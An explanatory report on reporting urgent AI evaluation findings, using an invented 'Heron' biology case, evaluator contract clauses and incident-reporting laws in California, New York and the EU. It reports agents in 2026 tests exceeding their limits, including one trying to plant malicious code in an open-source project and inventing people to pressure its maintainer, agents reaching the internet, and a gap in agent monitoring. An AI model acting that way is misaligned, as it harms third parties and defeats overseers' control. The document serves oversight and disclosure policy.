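AI evaluators have no standard script for an urgent call, but they do have a standard for written reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmark tests in developers' public reports on new models. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover most of what a duty officer needs to know about the evidence, but none covers a request or a deadline.

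| Item in an urgent message | Why the recipient needs it | In STREAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint (a version saved at one point in training) | To block the right version | Yes |
| Test and threshold | To know what the danger is | Yes |
| Successes and number of runs | To see how much evidence there is | Yes, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Safeguards on or off | To judge whether ordinary users could get the same result | Yes |
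| Confidence that the finding is real | To decide how costly a response it justifies | Partly, through statistical uncertainty and disagreements between evaluators |
| What is still unknown | To know what to check next | Yes, for notable uncertainties |
| Action requested | To know what decision to make | No |
| Time by which to act | To know how long checking can take | No |

STREAM includes a statement of how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, but it doesn't include a deadline for a reply or a named recipient. These omissions make sense for a public report, which people usually read after the developer has decided to release the model. STREAM's reporting template is also three pages long, which is too much to read over the phone.

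The standard covers benchmark tests, so it is less useful for reporting an event. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, also excludes evaluations of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. A tester who reports an event should add when the behaviour started, whether it is still going on, and which outside systems the model may have reached.

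Leaving out a detail of the test can make a score misleading. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers later used a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A duty officer who heard only "59%, same as last time" would not have known that the new model was better at virology.

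None of the three reports specified concretely what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion. A tester can do this in one sentence, such as "This finding no longer counts as orange if the model copied its answers from a file left in the test environment." The duty officer then knows which check matters most. UK AISI also favours report templates and explicit statements of uncertainty. An evaluation log could display a one-page template with the eight items, and the contractor could write "unknown" where necessary instead of delaying the call.

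### The Friday-night call

In the invented case, the contractor fills in the template and reads it to the duty officer:

> This is an orange finding. An unreleased model, Heron checkpoint 50, passed the threshold on the novice biology test in 3 of 10 runs, with safeguards off. I've read the three transcripts and I'm fairly confident the successes are real. The network log shows no connections outside the test. We don't know how often the model would succeed in more runs, or whether the safeguards would stop it. Testers can still use the model. Please block access for everyone by 22:00, or tell me why not. Could you read that back?

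The message takes less than a minute to read. The duty officer reads back from her notes that Heron, checkpoint 15, passed the novice biology threshold in 3 of 10 runs with safeguards off, and that she must block access or explain her decision by 22:00. The contractor corrects her, "Checkpoint five-zero, not one-five." She changes her note and repeats "five-zero", and the contractor confirms it.

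Without the correction, she would have blocked an old version of the model and left the dangerous one available. Everyone would have believed the problem was under control, and the record would have shown a prompt response. Reading numbers digit by digit from the start would make this mistake less likely.

The contractor also asks her to explain in her own words what the model can do and what is still uncertain. People can repeat a sentence accurately without understanding it, especially when it contains terms they don't know. If she replies that the model fails 70% of the time and so can't be very dangerous, she has missed that someone who can run it as often as they like may need only one success. An exact read-back would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

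### Using chat and protecting dangerous details

Written chat avoids some of these problems, because people can copy and paste a checkpoint number instead of having to hear it correctly. But a thumbs-up or a "seen" mark is only an acknowledgement. For chat to work as read-back, the recipient has to type out the model, the finding and the action she will take, and the sender has to check her reply and confirm it. Pasting the original message back doesn't show that she read it. She also shouldn't let an AI assistant write the reply, since it could accurately summarize a message she hasn't opened.

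Nobody may be watching the chat on a Friday night, so the contractor should phone first and send the written version during the call. The duty officer can then copy the checkpoint number from the written version when she blocks access. UR Medicine Labs similarly faxes a copy of every result that a caller requests by phone.

The written version may reach more people than the contractor intended, because company chats often have many members and people forward messages. If the model is already working inside the company's systems, it may be able to read the chats too. The message should therefore name the kind of capability but leave out anything that would help someone use it, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol or a working exploit. The message can link to the transcripts in a restricted folder.

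Outside evaluators have rules for leaving sensitive details out of their published reports. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, withholds hazardous material and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, which can vouch for them in the public report. An urgent message needs something quicker. The contractor can say that the missing details wouldn't change the request, and name a second person who has permission to read them. Without that assurance, a recipient might assume that a deliberately vague message is based on weak evidence.

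### Closing the case

Once the contractor confirms the read-back, the duty officer is responsible for the finding. She asks the security desk to block checkpoint 50, and the desk reads the number back to her. Someone at the desk then tries to open the model with an ordinary tester's account, because the block may not have taken effect everywhere, even if the settings show it. The duty officer records the time and result of that check.

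The finding stays on the open list while the engineer and the second reader examine the evidence on Saturday. Suppose they run the test 30 more times, bringing the total to 8 successes in 40 runs. The estimated success rate falls from 30% to 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 36%. The engineer must phone the duty officer with the new figures and ask for another read-back.

Corrections can easily fail to reach the people who need them. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review of laboratory mistakes, cites a study in which laboratories corrected 0.01% of results but documented telling the responsible person in only 58% of those cases. Provisional evaluation findings will probably change much more often than laboratory results, so anyone who received the first version should also receive the correction.

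If the case is still open when the duty officer's weekend ends, she hands it to a named successor, who reads it back to her. In the Australian system, a doctor who hadn't finished the follow-up could forward a result to a colleague without removing it from the list, which is useful for such handovers.

The head of safety closes the case, not the duty officer, who would be judging her own response. Before closing it, the head of safety and the chief executive decide about internal use, and somebody checks that their decision is in force. The contractor also gets a copy of the closing note before the case is closed. They have read the transcripts and can object if the note describes something milder than what they reported.

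## When an outside evaluator makes the finding

So far the contractor has been able to phone the duty officer, who could block the model herself. Suppose instead that the contractor works for a separate testing company and uses Heron over the internet. The contractor can end the test but can't stop the developer's own staff from using the model. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the contractor to discuss the result with anyone except a project manager at the developer, who has gone home for the weekend.

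### Results for patients at home

Medical laboratories have a similar problem with outpatients. A laboratory can phone a ward at any hour and reach somebody near the patient. An outpatient is at home, the doctor who ordered the test may have left for the night, and the doctor and the laboratory often work for different organisations.

The laboratory at Son Espases hospital in Palma, Spain, tests samples from its own wards and clinics and from primary care centres, prisons and county hospitals. If its staff can't reach the doctor who ordered an outpatient's test, they call 061, the emergency health number. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* (Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the calls from 2017. The laboratory found 136 critical results for outpatients. Staff reported 96, failed to get through about one, and used their discretion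 not to call about the rest. No calls about primary care patients failed.

The median outpatient call took 21 minutes, compared with 15 for patients on the wards. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues credit the emergency number with a considerable fall in failed calls, but they give no earlier failure rate, so the size of the fall is unknown. They also cite American laboratories that gave up after an average of 46 minutes when trying to report an outpatient's result, whereas the staff in Palma have somebody else to call at that point.

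An outside evaluator has no emergency number to reach someone with authority over the model. The people it reports to may also want to meet a release date, and the evaluator may want another contract from the same developer.

### Four places to take a serious finding

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements for handling serious findings. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually in the developer's offices. The same choices arise when an evaluator tests a model remotely.

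The simplest arrangement is to have no formal route. The evaluator tells its usual contacts, and the developer handles the finding through its existing processes. Developers have to commit to very little, so more of them may agree to take part. METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, seems to have worked this way. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. When METR found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But fixing a bug takes little effort, and a request to halt a training run would have been a much harder test of this arrangement. METR's public report describes no procedure for a case in which Anthropic refused to act.

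A developer can instead hold a senior safety employee accountable for every finding. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is an obvious candidate. This keeps a finding from staying with the team whose work the evaluator is examining and fits into a company's existing structure. However, that employee may have reasons to play down bad news or may lack the authority to act on it, and the evaluator then has no one else to report to.

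If management does too little about a finding, the evaluator can take it to an oversight body, such as the board. That body has to be truly independent and able to compel action, and the contract has to define when a concern is serious enough to take there. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who have finished their visit may not learn until the next one that the developer did nothing. The board would also have to name one member to take calls about urgent findings.

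Finally, the evaluator could report the finding to a government body, which may have the power to investigate and order changes even if the developer disputes it. The main objection is that developers may refuse to take part if evaluators can report them. While evaluations remain voluntary, a developer that allows them takes on legal and reputational risks that a less careful competitor avoids.

This worry is reasonable but may be exaggerated. Developers have let government institutes test their models for years, so they evidently accept that officials will learn some unwelcome things. They would probably object less to a narrow rule that covered only imminent threats and likely breaches of the law. A legal duty on every developer would address the worry more fully, because developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing an assessment.

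Charnock and colleagues favour contacting the senior employee first, then the oversight body, and a government only in exceptional cases. They don't specify which findings should trigger each step, and they set no time limits. An evaluator following their proposal could wait all weekend for the senior employee to reply.

### What existing arrangements say

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic had cooperated extensively by September 2025, giving government researchers models at several stages of development and internal security information, and changing its defences because of what they found.

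The institute can also lose this access quickly. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither the company nor the institute has publicly explained why. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models that month before the British tested them. The White House had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British minister told Stan that the institute would keep its early access (*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

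The dispute matters for urgent findings because a contract that provides for escalation to "the government" doesn't specify which government. An American developer might accept a call to the US government but not to the UK government.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to the government's announcement, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not include a procedure for urgent findings.

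More is public about METR's terms, though mostly those covering publication. When METR and the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. For a broader METR report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies shared private information and METR could publish without their approval, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed narrower limits on publication by the embedded evaluators he has promised to host. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party information, but it couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable.

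Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company hide bad results from the public. The clause would do less harm if the contract kept urgent reports separate, so that a developer who blocked the public report would still have been told about urgent findings by phone.

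The best public evidence on commercial evaluators is what developers said after incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI (2026) promised to review its outside testing and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes", which suggests that the old ones were unclear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company asked of every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should isolate the model from the internet by default, state in every prompt what it may and may not touch, and monitor each run live. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should end the run and alert a human. The published list doesn't specify when that human must tell Anthropic.

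### The UK institute's July tests

An incident at the AI Security Institute shows how a finding gets from an outside evaluator to a developer. In late July 2026, the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The models had open internet access and reduced safety filters, which were then standard in its cyber tests.

The institute later counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and acknowledged that its own choices had contributed, including some prompts that wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

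Researchers disagreed about what the behaviour meant. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more worried because similar behaviour was appearing in several developers' models. An evaluator doesn't need to settle that question before reporting the behaviour.

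| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 25 | The unsanctioned activity begins |
| July 28 | A security monitor flags unusual traffic, and the institute stops the runs within about an hour |
| July 28, later | The institute disables access to the models and briefs the National Cyber Security Centre |
| August 3 | The institute tells OpenAI |
| August 4 | The institute and OpenAI publish their accounts |

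Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which summarises the institute's technical report, reports the July 28 briefing. The August 3 date comes from OpenAI. Neither the institute's incident report nor Anthropic's August statement gives the date Anthropic heard.

OpenAI therefore learned of the incident six days after the institute detected it and one day before the public did. The institute had already stopped the agents, so the delay probably didn't prolong this attack. But OpenAI could have used those days to search for the same behaviour elsewhere and warn other testers. It had a specific reason to search because Irregular, a commercial evaluator, told it on July 29 about a separate incident in which its models had reached the internet.

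The institute may have had a good reason for part of the delay. Its staff spent hours and days reviewing all 122 runs, and OpenAI's model was involved in only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. They may not have known on July 28 that the model had done anything wrong. Still, a provisional call that day would have taken little effort. The institute briefed another part of the British government within hours, so it had a fast way to report urgent news, but this didn't extend to OpenAI.

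The two developers' models also affected each other. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI's account doesn't name the company. An evaluator with a separate confidentiality agreement with each developer might be unable to tell either of them everything that happened, even though each would need that information to understand what its own model did.

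### Clauses for an evaluation contract

The law firm Lowenstein sees the summer's incidents as raising questions of authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. An evaluator and a developer can settle many of these before the first run. Applied to the Friday-night finding, a contract might include these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Contacts | Each side names a duty officer and a backup who answer at any hour. |
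| Reporting | The evaluator phones within 15 minutes of opening a result that looks red or orange, even if it is still checking. |
| Reply | The developer reads the finding back, decides within an hour, and tells the evaluator what it has done. |
| Stopping | The evaluator may end its own runs without losing payment. If neither contact answers, the developer's security desk blocks the model at the evaluator's request. |
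| Escalation | If the developer misses its deadline, the evaluator may call a named board member. If that fails and a serious threat is imminent, it may call a named government body. |
| Confidentiality | No secrecy term delays an urgent report, a warning to someone whose systems a model is attacking, or a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. |
| Other developers | The evaluator may tell each developer how its model interacted with another company's. |
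| Evidence | Both sides keep the logs and transcripts until they agree to close the case. |
| Publication | The developer has a fixed period to correct errors and request redactions. The evaluator controls the text and states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. |
| Protection | The developer won't sue, withhold payment or end the contract because of a report in good faith. |

The developer and the evaluator each need a contact at the other because sometimes the developer makes the discovery, as Anthropic did in July when it had to notify Irregular about incidents in their tests. The evaluator also needs a reply because it can't see inside the company. Without a reply, the contractor couldn't know on Saturday whether anybody had blocked checkpoint 50.

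The security desk is the closest equivalent here to Palma's emergency number. It helps when nobody answers the phone, but because it works for the developer, it is much less useful when somebody answers and decides to do nothing. The board member and the government body are there for the second case.

A small testing company may not have enough bargaining power to get the government clause. It should still insist on the contacts, the deadlines and the right to warn victims, which place very little burden on an honest developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contract templates to save drafting time. A template would also help with bargaining, because a developer that struck out the escalation clause would have to explain why it refused a term its competitors had accepted.

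## Telling governments, affected organisations and other developers

So far, everyone who knows about Heron works for the developer or its evaluator, but others may need to know too. A government can warn others or prepare for an attack, a company whose servers a model has entered can shut it out, and another developer can check whether its own models have the same ability. But each recipient makes a leak more likely, and some may have their own uses for the information.

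A potassium result seldom concerns anyone beyond the patient and the people treating them, so the closest medical parallel to reporting an AI finding outside the developer is the reporting of infectious diseases. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. AI laws, by contrast, usually require a developer to report only after serious harm.

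### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to bring it closer to California's law, so it uses much the same definitions, but its reporting deadline is shorter.

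The EU AI Act puts a reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it accept specific deadlines.

| Law or code | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | If harm is imminent | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
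| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
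| EU code of practice | Serious incident | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline, but 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None of its own |

The 24-hour deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents. An imminent danger that has not yet hurt anyone usually doesn't count as one, so these deadlines do little to widen the duty to report. The reporting deadlines also start only when the developer knows about an incident. If a developer reads its transcripts once a week, up to seven days could pass before California's 15-day deadline starts.

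For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation in California and $300 million in the EU.

### A dangerous capability when nobody has been harmed

If the engineer's extra runs confirm that Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon, SB 53 would not require the developer to report this as an incident. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same is true of loss of control. The third kind is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind concerns a model that deceives its developer,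 which a biology score doesn't show.

California could still learn about Heron more slowly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. On a three-month schedule, it would take about six weeks on average before the office received a finding. The summaries also cover only internal use, so a developer might leave out a finding that matters mainly because criminals could misuse the model after release.

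New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The version the legislature first passed defined safety incidents to include certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as the theft of weights or a model acting without a user's request. The amendments replaced this with California's approach. But even the original wording required some kind of incident, and a developer could have argued that a test score wasn't one.

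The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Heron's score has led to none of these. Signatories to the code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they place the model on the market. The report should cover the biology result, but the AI Office might not receive it until months after the contractor's call.

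Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise both SB 53 and the EU Act for usually requiring reports only after harm has occurred. They would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never see the result, because the attack would happen outside its systems.

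These conditions are stricter than they look. At 18:00 on Friday, when testers could still use Heron and nobody was watching, the developer couldn't have ruled out a fast route to harm. By 22:00 the security desk had blocked access, which left more time and made an attack with Heron unlikely. A law built on the three conditions would not have required the developer to call the government that night unless somebody had already copied the weights.

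### Harm outside the test environment

SB 53's provision on deception comes closest to covering an event that harms no one. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exclusion makes sense for a test of deception, because the testers are trying to provoke deception. A developer would have a much weaker claim to the exclusion if a model tampered with its logs during a biology test. Cyber tests are harder to classify because testers ask the model to get past defences, and a developer could say that hiding from a monitor is part of the same behaviour.

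The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known death or injury, so the duty to report it under SB 53 would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In the UK institute's July tests, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. SB 53's deception provision doesn't seem to cover this, because the agent deceived a stranger and not its developer.

The EU code fits such events better. It gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples of such breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Signatories would have to report a breach even if no one had been injured. Whether this duty covers an event during a test depends on whether the Act applies to testing.

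All these reports go to public authorities. The incident-reporting duties in the three laws do not require the developer to phone the company whose servers its model has entered, although that company can often do the most to limit the damage. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A protocol should therefore require the developer to call the affected organisation before the regulator.

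### The exemption for research and testing

A developer can argue that the EU Act doesn't cover its evaluations. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Heron is unreleased and the contractor was testing it, so the exclusion applies on a plain reading.

Under the article, "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. This definition does not clearly fit an agent that escapes from a simulated network and reaches real servers, because the escape is accidental and nobody intended the agent to attack strangers. A regulator would have to argue that the exclusion depends on where the model acted, even if the testers meant it to stay inside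 the simulation.

If the model is already on the market, regulators have a stronger case that the duty to report incidents applies. They can also point out that a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. So the Act applies to some unreleased models, but this doesn't prove that the duty to report incidents starts as early.

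The argument that Heron's biology score is exempt looks strong, but it hardly matters because a score isn't a serious incident. The exemption matters much more for a break-in. Legislators presumably wanted to let researchers experiment without a regulator's involvement, and an attack on another company has little to do with that aim. The wording still gives the developer a real defence, but a cautious developer would report the break-in anyway, since a report takes a few hours and a fine could be very large.

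In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal reporting duty that excludes structured testing. An exclusion like this would spare officials thousands of reports about models that hacked a practice network because a tester asked them to. It could also exempt the most serious events of 2026, which began in structured tests. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a developer to report once a model affects a system whose owner had not offered it for the test.

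### Voluntary promises

Some developers have promised to report more than the law requires. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind *aims* to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. This aim applies where sharing the information would help the development of safe AI.

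This promise improves on the laws because it covers a capability that has harmed nobody. But Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is material, whether its own safeguards have mitigated it, and which authority is appropriate. The promise also sets no deadline. If Heron belonged to Google DeepMind, the company could reasonably say on Saturday that blocking access had mitigated the risk, and tell no one.

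In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Such sharing is valuable because developers use similar training methods. If Heron has become much better at guiding novices through laboratory work, a competitor's next model may show the same improvement, and the competitor might be using an older test that doesn't detect it.

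A developer may hesitate to tell a competitor how capable its unreleased model is. The developer can reveal less by describing the test and the kind of help the model gave, without explaining how it trained the model. Developers outside the Forum would still not hear about the finding unless somebody called them separately.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A developer that wants to report a capability may not know which part of the government to call. A biological finding, for example, could concern health officials, security agencies and the police. In June 2024, researchers proposed a system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities to solve this problem. A dual-use capability is useful for both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software.

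The proposal has three main roles. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, reports evidence of a capability. A *coordinator* inside the US government receives the report, judges its importance, and passes it on if necessary. *Defenders*, including government agencies organised in working groups with a lead agency for each subject, then analyse the danger and respond. Some reports would be voluntary and others compulsory. A finder could still contact an agency directly, because the system is meant to guarantee a minimum of information-sharing, not replace other routes.

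The precedent for telling outside parties about a dangerous capability is coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, and the maker gets time to fix it before the public hears about it. But an AI developer can only restrict its own model and can't stop other models from gaining the same capability. The people who need to do the most in response may run power grids or sell synthetic DNA, and a contractor testing Heron wouldn't know how to reach them all.

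The proposal includes two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks. The developer works with the government to use the model for defence, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools. In the other, an open-source tool for biological design becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded, but a report can still be useful because it lets the government follow the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

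Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to file too many reports, for fear of being punished for leaving something out, or too few, if they weren't sure that the law would protect them when they reported. The proposal therefore calls for a common language for reporting and sorting capabilities. A standards body or the Frontier Model Forum could lead its development.

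Part of the plan has become harder to carry out since 2024. It built on Executive Order 14110, which required developers to give the US government information about their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress could create a new reporting duty, as the proposal recommends. Without one, the coordinator would depend on companies to volunteer findings that involve no harm to anyone.

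A clearing house would also hold descriptions of many of the most dangerous capabilities in one place, which would make it an obvious target for spies. The coordinator could reduce this risk by keeping only a summary and a contact at the developer, and by letting defenders see the details at the developer's premises. Spies could then steal much less from the clearing house, although the analysis would be somewhat slower.

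### When another country needs to know

A capability can endanger people in countries where the developer has no office. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope, for example because existing rules exclude military uses?
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control?
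4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that people should assess them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and how severe is the harm?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident is escalated internationally, reported in a more limited alert, or discarded. An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated directly, even if no harm has been confirmed. The researchers took this idea from the smallpox rule. The comparison isn't exact, because a smallpox case already involves one very sick person, whereas a stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet. But it does support acting on a single case when waiting for more would be disastrous.

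Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases and variations of them. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms that build up slowly. For example, one image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, and judging each image separately would have missed how serious the whole episode was.

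The fourth criterion deals with this problem and would also suit the test incidents of 2026. If one agent leaves its test network, it may look like one team's configuration mistake, but if agents from several developers do so within weeks of each other, that suggests a shared weakness in how people test models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

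In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado accept that tests may reveal a risk before release, but they think the question of escalation arises once somebody observes the risk in real use. On that view, a dangerous test score such as the Heron result would not trigger an international response. Their near-miss criterion better fits an agent that escapes and is caught in time. They say an alert is the right result when a near miss reveals a risk that other developers or countries haven't adequately dealt with.

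They also found that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them. Governments therefore need a way to call developers too.

The researchers tested their own criteria at a desk, often with more information than anyone had during the incident. This can expose a badly worded rule, but it doesn't show that officials in two countries would reach the same answer under time pressure. Under the EU Act, for example, a developer would have to decide quickly whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a question that could take lawyers weeks to answer.

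### A short first notice

Because few facts are known in the first hours, cybersecurity law has organisations send a brief warning, then a fuller report, and explain the cause once they know it.

| Rules | First notice | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU network security directive (NIS2) | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller report |
| DORA, for financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the latest fuller report |
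| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for flaws that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix is available |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | 60 days after it is resolved |

The AI code requires reports in the same stages, but the first is due much later. Even for disruption of critical infrastructure, the most urgent kind of incident, a developer has two days, which is longer than a bank has to report a major computer failure. SB 53 does not require reports in stages, and a developer in California can take two weeks to submit its first report.

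A short first notice lets the developer report before it has finished checking, much as the contractor did when phoning the duty officer. The notice must be clearly provisional, and the developer must be able to withdraw it without penalty. Otherwise its lawyers will want to verify every sentence, and the first notice will take as long as the full report.

DORA also shows how to make a trigger measurable. Its thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption for more than 24 hours, and effects in at least two EU countries. An employee can check these against records without deciding what "serious" means. Similar thresholds would work for AI events, based for example on the number of outside systems an agent entered. They would be less useful for capability scores, where any cut-off is hard to set.

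The Cyber Resilience Act has a gap like the one in AI law. It requires companies to report a flaw once attackers are actively exploiting it, so a company whose own model discovers a flaw that nobody is exploiting has no duty under this rule to notify the authorities.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The best example of developers taking a capability finding to a government comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about tests of unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed.

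This finding was unusual because blocking the model would not have contained it. Once the researchers had seen the mathematics, anyone who stole their notes could use it, so the companies had to protect both the models and the results.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations started in the summer and stayed secret for months. Nobody had been hurt, the companies reported no deception by the models, and no duty in the three AI laws clearly required them to tell anyone.

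The NSA's requests in return are less certain. Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request and that Google's work had stopped in November. One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cited a New York Times account that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

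On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies publicly announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA didn't specify which systems were affected, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The three agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call.

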